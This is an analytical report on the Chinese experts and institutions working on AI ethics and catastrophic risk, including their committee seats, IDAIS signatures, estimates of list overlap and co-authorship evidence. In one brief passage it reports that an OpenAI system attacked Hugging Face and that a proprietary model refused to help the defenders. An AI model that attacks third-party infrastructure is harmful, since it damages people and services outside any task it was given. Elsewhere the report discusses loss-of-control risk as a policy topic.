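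This loose structure spared the government from choosing one institution over its rivals, but it also left nobody with clear authority over the companies. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues), technology analyst Paul Triolo calls the Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the country's most capable evaluator. But he found little public evidence that the lab can demand access to other developers' models before release, and it also builds advanced models of its own.

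CnAISDA was still active in July 2026, when it held a closed-door evening meeting at that year's conference. More than 70 people attended, including foreign delegates and embassy officials, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Xue spoke about assessing national AI capability, and others presented safety benchmarks and a model for rating the maturity of an organisation's safety work. Yao named three kinds of risk: misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". The last presumably means people lose the habit of thinking for themselves, which is closer to the usual subjects of AI ethics than most of his earlier warnings.

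In its account, I-AIIG says that CnAISDA will continue "representing China" but mentions no staff or budget. Triolo thinks foreign observers were wrong to expect a single Chinese institute. He thinks the work is split, with Shanghai building the tools for testing models and Beijing working out which risks to test for. If so, CnAISDA's lack of resources is a poor measure of the total effort, because the money and staff belong to its members.

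### How one seat leads to another

China has no published procedure for becoming an international expert on AI risk, but the careers of people who hold several seats suggest a common route:

1. A scholar reaches a senior post at a leading university or institute.
2. A ministry puts the scholar on an advisory committee, where officials see how they work.
3. The ministry gives them a more prominent position, with a title that foreigners recognise.
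4. They build contacts abroad through research, study or unofficial diplomacy.
5. Foreign organisers invite them, and the invitations make them more useful at home.

Xue fits this pattern well. He was running Tsinghua's school of public policy when the science ministry put him on its 27-member strategic advisory committee in November 2017. The ministry made him chairman of the Governance Committee in 2019, and by 2024 he was signing IDAIS statements. But he made many of his foreign contacts much earlier, as a doctoral student and lecturer in the United States, so the steps can come in a different order.

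The 2017 committee shows how much rank mattered at the second step. According to CSET, 17 of its members (63%), including its chairman, Pan Yunhe, belonged to one of the two national academies, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Five more came from companies, three were researchers, and only Xue and Liu Zhong were there simply as professors. Wang Zhigang, who announced the committee, was minister of science when the ministry later formed the Governance Committee, so he had already had a chance to see Xue's work.

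However, the other members did not advance very far by this route, despite their rank and early service. The result of comparing the 27 names with later lists follows.

| Later role | People on the later list | Members of the 2017 committee among them |
|---|---|---|
| Governance Committee, 2019 | 7 | Xue |
| Chinese signatories of the first four IDAIS statements | 25 | Xue |
| Chinese members of the two UN bodies, 2023 and 2026 | 4 | None |
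| CnAISDA leaders named by AI Frontiers | 7 | Xue |

None of the 17 academicians is on any of these lists. Many may have had no interest in governance, since the committee's job was to advise on major AI projects and some of them worked in other sciences. Xue studied policy and knew how to discuss it with foreigners. These advantages probably mattered more than seniority once the first post had made him known to the ministry.

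The academician Gao Wen, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on the dangers of self-improving AI, directs Peng Cheng Laboratory. Elmgren and Guest thought the laboratory's close links to the military made it less suitable as a foreign partner, which may help explain why he did not sign an IDAIS statement. Zheng Nanning, another academician and a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, had access to China's top leaders without belonging to the circle of experts that foreigners meet. He briefed the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, on AI in April 2025. Concordia AI had no record of him speaking publicly about frontier safety before that July, when he warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control.

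Foreign organisers help to keep that circle small. Elmgren and Guest recommended I-AIIG for international cooperation, and described Xue and Fu as both concerned about extreme risks and well connected to Chinese policymakers. This is sensible advice for an organiser who has 20 places to fill and wants guests who can take a message back to Beijing. But it favours people who already have connections, and makes an unknown researcher with a better argument less likely to be invited.

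### How large the pool is

Counting the members of the World Internet Conference's AI committee would greatly exaggerate the number of Chinese experts on ethics or catastrophic risk. The members include foreigners and people from industry, and the committee also deals with technical standards and industrial development. It had more than 170 members when it first met in November 2024, according to China Daily, along with 24 vice-chairs and eight advisers in its leadership.

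The committee has a broad membership, but its leaders are a small group of more familiar people who also meet each other elsewhere. Four of the six chairs are Chinese: Wang Jian, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360. Zeng was on the UN Advisory Body at the time, Wang later joined the UN's scientific panel, and Zhang is a founder of IDAIS. Wendy Hall, one of the two foreign chairs, had also served on the Advisory Body.

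A new working group on AI safety at TC260 has a similar mix. Zhou Bowen became its chair in March 2026. One of his four deputies is CAICT's Wei Kai, an IDAIS signatory and CnAISDA leader, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The other three, who are not IDAIS signatories, come from the national computer emergency response team, an information security centre and a research institute of the police ministry.

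Lawyers are better evidence of a wider pool, because several have recently begun to work on extreme risk. In spring 2026, two groups of scholars who draft proposals for a Chinese AI law, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one at Zhang Linghan's university, published articles that covered loss of control. The Academy group wanted developers to monitor their models for signs of a catastrophic failure. At Tongji University in Shanghai, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe proposed a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source models. But Concordia AI noticed that the two drafting groups increasingly shared members, so there may be fewer independent views than publications.

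Jiang (2026) reported in *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework* that 16 scientific societies also issued a joint initiative on AI governance in April 2026, which called for guarding against risks. The number of societies gives little indication of how many individuals worked on the initiative.

### Fu Ying against Yoshua Bengio

Members of this circle disagree on some issues. In her February 2025 article on CnAISDA for the South China Morning Post, Fu defended open-source AI against Bengio, who had warned that open-sourcing increasingly powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

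Her argument works better for ordinary software than for AI models. When a volunteer finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers can publish a fix. A model is mostly billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program, and its developer cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. If the flaw is a dangerous ability, finding it also helps attackers locate it.

Another advantage of open models is that defenders can use them without a company's permission. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, gives an example in the collection by Graylin and colleagues. In summer 2026, after OpenAI's system attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, defenders used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 because an American proprietary model had refused to help. This example supports Fu's argument about cyberattacks, where defenders can repair a weakness quickly.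 It is much less relevant to biological weapons, since nobody can repair human bodies as quickly as software.

Fu's position also suits China, whose companies publish many of the leading open models, though that does not make it wrong. It is in some tension with the initiative CnAISDA presented in Paris, which called for the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text refers to their distribution (分发). Fu could reconcile the two by supporting open release for all but the most dangerous models. Despite their dispute, she and Bengio both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai five months later.

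### Dong Ting on the "apparent consensus"

Dong (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay published in China Daily and on the website of Fu's own centre. Dong asks why countries compete as fiercely as before when their experts agree that AI threatens human survival, and answers that defining the risk has itself become a form of competition. Xue's institute also lists Dong Ting as a reviewer of its report on the July 2026 meeting.

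Governments and companies can promote the definition of AI risk that suits them, because nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction which risk is the greatest. Nuclear blasts and climate change, by contrast, can be measured. According to Dong, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies essential partners in controlling it. Europe emphasises ethics, which builds on its experience of regulating data. China's claim that AI safety is a global public good challenges Western dominance. Companies promote their own definitions when they choose safety tests on which their products do well.

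Dong lists the Chinese slogan among the self-interested ones, which is unusual for a writer so close to CnAISDA, though Dong describes it more kindly than the American position. Dong also treats ethics and existential risk as rival emphases, but attributes them to Europe and the United States, not to two groups of Chinese researchers. Xue led the drafting of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good.

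Dong's account of the United States was already out of date, because Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Dong's theory also does not easily explain why some Chinese scientists sign calls for limits that would bind Chinese developers too, though it explains Fu's defence of open-source AI much better. A claim can also be both self-interested and true. Dong partly accepts this, writing that technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

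In the essay, Dong recommends letting countries try different forms of governance and learn from each other, rather than adopting a single global framework. Like Xue's agile governance, this approach suits reversible harms, but one country's failed experiment with a dangerous model could harm all the others.

### What advisers can say in public

Chinese advisers work for institutions that depend on the Party's approval. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, so universities' research priorities stay in line with national aims. An adviser who loses officials' trust also loses influence over them. Advisers are therefore safer presenting AI risk as a reason for international cooperation and better technology than naming a Chinese company as the danger or asking China to slow down.

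The Paris initiative stays within these limits. It calls for cooperation against terrorists' use of AI, more safety research and help for developing countries. It does not mention state surveillance or a pause in development. The English version opposes "the manipulation of public opinion", whereas the Chinese version mentions only producing and spreading false information. The difference may be a translator's choice, but the subject is awkward in China because the state manages public opinion.

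These limits still allow plenty of discussion of catastrophe. Both versions of the initiative mention catastrophic and existential risks to humanity, although the English one calls for warning "thresholds" and the Chinese one only for warnings. Yao was far blunter at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi had sent him a public letter of praise not long before. His standing may have protected him, and a younger scientist might well be more careful.

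Official documents can be more reserved about long-term risks than the experts who contribute to them. Elmgren and Guest found that an early draft of a TC260 technical standard mentioned such risks, including deception by AI and help with biological weapons. When officials began to turn the standard into a more authoritative national one, the first draft of the national version left these risks out. The reason is not public, and it may only be that the standard covered existing chatbots.

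### Whether advisers have moved policy

The expert advisers may also influence the leadership. Official language about AI risk has become much stronger since 2024.

| Date | Occasion | Official position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum, a meeting of Party leaders on economic and social plans | China should set up a system of AI safety supervision |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" that call for monitoring, warnings and emergency response |
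| July 2026 | Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference | AI must remain safe, reliable and controllable |
| September 2026 | Statement by the minister of state security | China should quickly build a comprehensive system to control AI risks |
| November 2026 | Essay in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal | An "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival |

An official explainer of the Third Plenum's decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that China also needed research on frontier safety. Xi gave his speech on 17 July 2026, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that he promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines,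 so he treated ethics as one way to keep AI under control. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, also described AI as an area of global technological competition, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, according to a 10 September headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

The Qiushi essay is the most explicit. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the essay warned that AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

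Chinese scientists signed warnings in 2023, before any of these statements, so they could have influenced the leadership. Singer and colleagues thought the Politburo session suggested that they might have. However, AI also became much more capable over the same period, which could have worried leaders even without the scientists' warnings. The Politburo did hear from an expert, Zheng, but he was not one of the people who had been campaigning on the subject.

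The policy entrepreneurs more clearly influenced the safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. They brought the idea from abroad, and the commitments closely resemble those that international companies had made in Seoul seven months earlier. CnAISDA released an updated version in July 2025, which committed companies to preventing risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks and dropped the earlier references to AI agents and robots. The commitments had little visible effect on what companies did. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

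Visitors to the 2026 conference disagreed about how far official thinking had changed. People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, that "safety" still meant mainly security and control of information. He also found that loss of control over AI was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. Triolo, writing in the same collection, thought Xi's remarks were groundbreaking and that the focus on security and information control was beginning to shift. The regulator's warning in September supports Triolo's view of what officials say. Graylin may still be right about the laboratories, where developers told him the existing rules were already a burden.

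## What the cases share, where they differ and what overlapping membership shows

Scholars who write about both subjects do not always sit on committees for both, and committee members do not always write equally about both. Yang Qingfeng has written at length about ethics and superintelligence without holding any known state, UN or IDAIS position. Huang Tiejun was on the Governance Committee and signed the Beijing red lines, but his writing on ethics is better documented. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) reviewed the country's ethical guidelines and its research on governance technology four years before Huang signed the red lines.

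### The main people compared

The table lists the seats and published work of 13 scholars. The IDAIS column shows how many of the four statements from 2023 to 2025 each scholar signed. A dash means that no public record is known, though one may exist.

| Person | State seat on AI ethics or governance | UN seat | IDAIS | Published work on present harms | Published work on catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
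| Zeng Yi | Governance Committee; national and academy ethics committees | Advisory Body, UNESCO, WHO | 3 | Own principles, tests of models | Own arguments for extinction risk |
| Xue Lan | Governance Committee (chair) | Public administration, internet governance | 3 | Own work on liability and enforcement | Own warnings, joint *Science* paper |
| Huang Tiejun | Governance Committee | – | 1 | Joint review of ethical guidelines | Signed statement only |
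| Gao Qiqi | Governance Committee | – | 1 | Part of *Science* paper | Joint *Science* paper |
| Zhou Bowen | Governance Committee; standards group on AI safety (chair) | – | 0 (attended one) | – | "45-degree law", his laboratory's risk framework |
| Andrew Yao | – | – | 4, plus London | Remarks on data security | Own argument about missing guarantees |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | – | – | 4, plus London | Part of *Science* paper | Own call for safety spending |
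| Zhang Linghan | Two ministries' committees, on networks and cybersecurity law | Advisory Body | 0 | Own work on data and algorithms | Contributor to a joint report |
| Yang Qingfeng | – | – | 0 | Led report on AI ethics | Own article and reports on superintelligence |
| Duan Weiwen | – | – | 0 | Own work on AI ethics | Adviser to Yang's report |
| Chen Xiaoping | – (set up a professional association's ethics committee) | – | 0 | Own remarks on jobs, ageing and inequality | – |
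| Wang Jian | – | Scientific Panel | 0 | – | – |
| Song Haitao | National standards group on robots | Scientific Panel | 0 | Work on robot safety | – |

Only Zeng and Xue have an entry in every column, and Xue's UN seats are not specifically about AI. Zeng is therefore the only person with state seats on AI ethics, UN seats on AI and his own published argument about extinction. This makes him the obvious example of the Chinese pattern, though he is not typical of it.

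The UN column overlaps little with the others. Neither Song nor Wang was on the 2019 committee or any of the four IDAIS lists. Yet the World Internet Conference made Wang chief expert of its AI committee, the South China Morning Post reported. China's internet regulator said the committee would help promote the country's perspective on governing AI. So officials can trust someone with no known record on ethics or catastrophic risk to speak about AI governance.

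Yao, Xue and the others differ mainly in expertise. For example, Zhang Linghan writes about data law, and Yang about what obligations people might have to a machine. None of the 13 is known to have dismissed another's subject as not worth studying.

### How surprising the overlap is

Up to and including the 2024 Venice meeting, IDAIS had 17 signatories based in China, not counting Chen Xin in Zurich and Yang-Hui He in London. Three of the 17 (Xue, Zeng and Huang) also sat on the seven-member Governance Committee. Whether three is a lot depends on how many people the organisers could have chosen from.

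Suppose the pool contains *N* experts. Someone draws seven names at random for the committee, puts them back, and later draws 17 for IDAIS. Each committee member then has a 17/*N* chance of being drawn again, so the expected overlap is 7 × 17/*N*, or 119/*N*. The chance that exactly *k* of the seven are drawn again is

P(*k*) = C(7, *k*) × C(*N* − 7, 17 − *k*) / C(*N*, 17)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The top line counts the ways to pick *k* committee members and fill the other places with outsiders, and the bottom line counts all possible lists of 17. For a pool of 50, the chances of no overlap, one person and two people are about 4%, 19% and 32%. These add up to 55%, which leaves 45% for three or more.

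The table gives results for four pool sizes. The third, 170, is roughly the size of the World Internet Conference's AI committee, which includes foreigners. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the signatories from Shanghai in 2025. Gao's signature there brought the overlap to four and the total to 25.

| Pool size | Expected overlap, 17 signatories | Chance of three or more | Expected overlap, 25 signatories | Chance of four or more |
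|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4 | 45% | 3.5 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 9% | 1.75 | 6% |
| 170 | 0.7 | 2% | 1.0 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.1% | 0.35 | 0.02% |

If the experts were selected at random, this overlap would be unremarkable in a pool of 50 people but almost impossible in a pool of 500. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate fish populations, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones are in the next catch. Applied to the experts, the method gives a pool of 7 × 17/3, or about 40 people. Adding the Shanghai signatories gives about 44. The two estimates are not independent, because the longer list contains the shorter one.

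The estimate is probably too low, because experts are not chosen at random. Organisers look for people they have heard of, and the same few are well known to everyone. Suppose there are 500 experts, but 30 prominent ones get four-fifths of the places on each list. On average, those 30 would hold 5.6 of the committee's seats and 13.6 of the IDAIS signatures, and the expected overlap among them alone would be 5.6 × 13.6/30, or about 2.5. A pool of 500 can therefore produce as much overlap as a random draw from 50. Whether to call this pool large or small is partly a matter of wording, but the other 470 people exist and some of them are chosen.

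The two draws were also not independent. IDAIS may have invited Xue because he chaired the committee. If so, his signature resulted from the first appointment, and he should be left out of the calculation. That leaves six members, 16 signatories and an overlap of two. In a pool of 99, the chance of an overlap of at least two is about 25%, compared with 9% in the original calculation with a pool of 100. Removing one person changes the result this much because the numbers are so small.

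Prominence alone does not explain the result, however. Of the 27 members of the science ministry's 2017 committee, most of them very senior, only Xue has signed an IDAIS statement. Four of the seven members of the Governance Committee have signed, including Xue, who sat on both. The two committees had 33 different members in total. If all 33 had been equally likely to sign, the chance that all four signatories would come from the Governance Committee would be less than one in 1,000. The comparison is rough because the older committee had a different job, but it suggests that people who worked on AI governance were much more likely to sign than people who were merely eminent.

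The overlap can support the claim that organisers choose from a small group, but it cannot show whether the members of that group regard ethics and catastrophe as one subject. The formula for expected overlap uses only the size of the pool and the lengths of the lists. It would give 2.4 for a pool of 50 experts who had all published on extinction risk, and also for a pool of 50 in which nobody had mentioned it before the invitation came and everyone invited signed.

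### Shared seats in other countries

Serving on the same body is not enough to show that researchers form a single community, in China or in the English-speaking world. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had 24 senior advisers, who reviewed a draft. They included Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led work on the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights. Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, were also advisers, as were Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Few people would conclude from this that Narayanan and Hinton belong to the same community.

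The report also became narrower, while its advisers remained mixed. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The 2026 edition leaves these out to focus on frontier AI risks, though it still discusses jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say it should complement other bodies' work on broader concerns, such as that of the UN's Scientific Panel. An organisation can therefore bring the two groups together and still treat their subjects separately.

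The comparison is inexact because Narayanan and Hinton are different people on one list, whereas Zeng himself holds posts in both fields. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who leads a programme with Zeng, is a closer match. According to the World Internet Conference's *Leads of AI Safety and Governance Promotion Program* (2025), he was the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and is co-director of a China–UK centre for AI ethics and governance. He has held titles in both fields in Britain, where the division between them is well known. One person with such titles does not make the two fields a single community, in Britain or in China.

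Repeated appointments also occur outside China. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, co-chairs the Scientific Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany are senior advisers to the report and members of the panel. Casper and Mindermann list 14 people on the steering committee for the Singapore Consensus, eight of whom had signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements. Half of those eight work outside China. International organisers seem to rely on people they already know, so the repeated Chinese names are not in themselves evidence that the Chinese state arranges the invitations.

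### What co-authorship can measure

Co-authorship is better evidence of a community than committee seats, because researchers mostly choose their own collaborators. Roytburg and Miller measured it for papers on AI ethics and safety in four steps:

1. They collected 102,329 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025.
2. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left the 6,442 papers they analysed, by 20,690 authors.
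3. They labelled each paper by its terms. About 45% had only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and 9.5% both.
4. They kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and linked any two who had written together.

Overall, 83.1% of ties were within a field. The share was 73.5% for ties involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for ties involving an ethics researcher. If the two groups had mixed at random, about half of the ties would have been within a field, so the separation is real.

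The overall figure still needs careful interpretation, because about half of these authors had used terms from both fields. The three percentages are exactly consistent with a division into only two groups. For each tie between safety and ethics, they imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83%, are within a field. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either excluded the authors who used both sets of terms from this calculation or assigned each of them to one field. If they excluded them, the figure omits the researchers most likely to connect the fields.

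They also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of at most five co-authorships. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were linked, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels. But the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0%, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be linked to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Some of the distance between the fields therefore comes from ethics itself being loosely connected.

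No one appears to have published a similar study of Chinese researchers. The closest is Yu and Lei's *Characteristics and Trends of the Network Structure in AI Ethics Research* (2024), which examines the network behind Chinese journal papers on AI ethics. It covers only ethics, so it cannot show whether safety researchers form a separate group. *Research progress in AI ethics risk based on citespace*, which maps Chinese and foreign papers from 2014 to 2024, has the same limitation. It does report that Chinese researchers paid attention to "human–machine symbiosis", the central idea in Zeng's work, so the idea is not his alone.

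Studies of what Chinese ethics papers discuss are more informative, though they can't replace a study of who works with whom. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* (Zhu, 2022) covers 262 articles from leading Chinese social science journals, nearly all published in 2019 or 2020. Privacy came up most often (99 times), followed by equality (95) and threats to human agency (88). The third category includes the possibility of a "singularity", in which AI rapidly surpasses people, so at least some ethics scholars were discussing very advanced AI well before the warnings of 2023. But it also includes whether a person could marry an AI and whether a machine could be a moral agent, so fewer than 88 articles must be about losing control. Zhu does not give the number.

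Zhu searched only for the Chinese phrase for "AI ethics", so the search would have missed papers on governance or anquan by people who never use the word lunli. If China does have a separate safety camp, this search would not have found it.

Jiang's master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (2025), compares 844 Chinese articles with 598 from the European Union. Jiang's topics include "uncontrollability" (AI behaviour beyond human understanding or control), which is listed as a particular concern of Chinese scholars. Jiang took the topics from five earlier Chinese works, including one by Duan Weiwen. This shows that Chinese scholars raise the idea in writing on ethics, but not how prominent it is there. The term could also cover failures that are not catastrophic, such as a self-driving car braking for no reason.

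### Whether one argument joins the two concerns

A scholar can write about both fairness and extinction without connecting them. A stricter test is whether the scholar's argument about catastrophe depends on a premise about ethics, or the other way round.

Zeng passes this test most clearly, because he argues that a superintelligence would learn how to treat weaker beings from how people treat them. He had a related idea years before his public warnings. In an interview that Zhu quotes, Zeng said that principles centred on humans might not suit a future AI that became conscious or a moral agent. He then tried to get "harmonious symbiosis" into UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. According to Zhu, some representatives could not accept the word "harmony", and the final text has "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" instead. Zeng was using an ethics appointment to promote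 an idea that later became his answer to superintelligence, though the recommendation kept little of that connection.

Yang passes too, because his rule that a superintelligence should accept shutdown comes from the moral principle of treating people as ends. Xue passes without using a moral theory, by arguing that the same slow institutions have to deal with both unfair algorithms and runaway models. The *Science* paper and the Governance Committee's texts mostly list the two concerns together, which is a weaker connection. Yao's argument about missing guarantees does not depend on ethics, and Zhang Linghan's known work on data law does not depend on catastrophic risk.

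The three scholars each join the subjects in a different way, which is some evidence for the one-community hypothesis. But the test has a serious weakness, because Western arguments about catastrophe are often ethical too. Roytburg and Miller trace much of AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and to effective altruism, a movement that treats preventing extinction as a moral priority. The English-speaking world still divided despite these ethical foundations, and some critics in AI ethics objected to that moral theory itself.

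The two fields' complaints about each other may be a better sign of separate camps. Roytburg and Miller describe the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to put into practice. Xue's remark about slogans resembles the second complaint, but it also applied to his own committee's principles. A Chinese version of the first is harder to find, apart from the unnamed sceptics whom Yang and colleagues mention.

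### Whether the warnings came first

Many of the experts' warnings came before official policy, which suggests that they weren't simply repeating it, though how many came earlier depends on which official statement counts. Of the 25 Chinese signatories on the first four IDAIS lists, four had signed before China joined the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, 13 before the Party's call for AI safety supervision in July 2024, and 17 before the Politburo's study session in April 2025. The other eight first signed in Shanghai, after all three. All 25 had signed by the time Xi Jinping spoke about losing control in July 2026.

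The Bletchley Declaration may be the fairest dividing line, since it mentioned catastrophic harm and China's government signed it. By that standard, only Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhang HongJiang of BAAI were clearly early, along with Xue and Gao if their co-authored paper came out before the declaration. But the Beijing statement of March 2024, in which the IDAIS signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", went much further than a sentence in a diplomatic text.

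Public dates also don't show what officials had said in private. According to IDAIS, senior officials who met the scientists in Beijing were enthusiastic about the red lines. The organisers had an interest in saying so, but if they were right, those who signed at later meetings had reason to think signing was safe. The Governance Committee's 2019 sentence on more advanced AI had also made research into future risks respectable.

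Even later, there was no single official line to repeat, since two bodies close to the state could evidently disagree about how much loss of control mattered. In late 2025, at about the time of Zeng's World Internet Conference report, a major state-affiliated think tank published its own report on AI safety. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the think tank accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. The following July, Xue called loss of control the most concerning risk.

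The timing is therefore evidence against the idea that these scholars only follow instructions. It helps less to distinguish the three hypotheses, because early warnings could come from members of a single community or from trusted advisers who felt freer than others to speak.

### The best case for each hypothesis

The **one-community hypothesis** is best supported by evidence from people who don't hold important positions. Yang's writers and advisers discuss superintelligence as a question of ethics, and the large team behind Zeng's benchmark tested for both hate speech and self-replication. Some institutions also combine the two subjects in their names, such as the "Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety" at BAAI, which Zeng directed in 2019, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*.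 There is no known Chinese equivalent of the quarrel over the 2023 pause letter.

But the lack of public quarrels doesn't show that these scholars form a community. Yang's report and the IDAIS statements, for example, have no listed contributors in common. People who rarely meet have few chances to quarrel, and scholars who depend on official approval may prefer not to argue in public. Much of the evidence from less famous researchers comes from two groups, led by Zeng and Yang, who both have unusual theories connecting AI ethics and catastrophic risk.

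The best evidence for the **expert-pool hypothesis** is how often the same names recur, as the calculation shows for the Governance Committee and IDAIS. *China's Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Development in an Emergent Community of Practice* (2022), a study of policymaking, provides independent support. It describes a "relatively stable group of actors" from government, universities and companies, which government actors cultivate and lead. Zhu likewise found that prominent scholars hold the most important positions on the ethics committees and that most of their concerns were included in the guidelines. If the hypothesis is right, it is enough to explain why Xue and Huang are on both lists.

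The hypothesis explains invitations much better than what people write. A small pool of people might account for Gao's signature in Shanghai, but not for a philosopher without a known state post who publishes on superintelligence when few others do. It also does not explain why the other 26 members of the 2017 committee stayed outside IDAIS. The hypothesis could meet both objections if it were revised to hold that officials and foreign organisers choose from a small group *within* AI governance, and that membership of the group depends on expertise as well as rank. This is more plausible than the idea that a few people fill every seat, but it is also less specific to China.

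The senior-overlap hypothesis can explain why Xue and Zeng move easily between the two subjects while the people around them seem to specialise. Most of the younger IDAIS signatories are technical researchers, few of whom are known for work on fairness or privacy. Yang's advisers are mostly philosophers, lawyers and media scholars. Without the leading figures, the two groups might have little contact.

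This hypothesis also has the least direct evidence, because it is about ordinary researchers and nobody seems to have measured how they work together. Different specialities alone are not evidence of separate camps. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin are also a problem for the hypothesis, because neither has a known ethics post.

A Chinese version of Roytburg and Miller's study could test this. Researchers would need to include papers on anquan as well as lunli, label the authors, and then remove everyone with a national or UN seat from the network. If the senior-overlap hypothesis is right, this should cut many more ties between the two subjects than removing equally well-connected authors without such seats. If the one-community hypothesis is right, most of the ties should remain.
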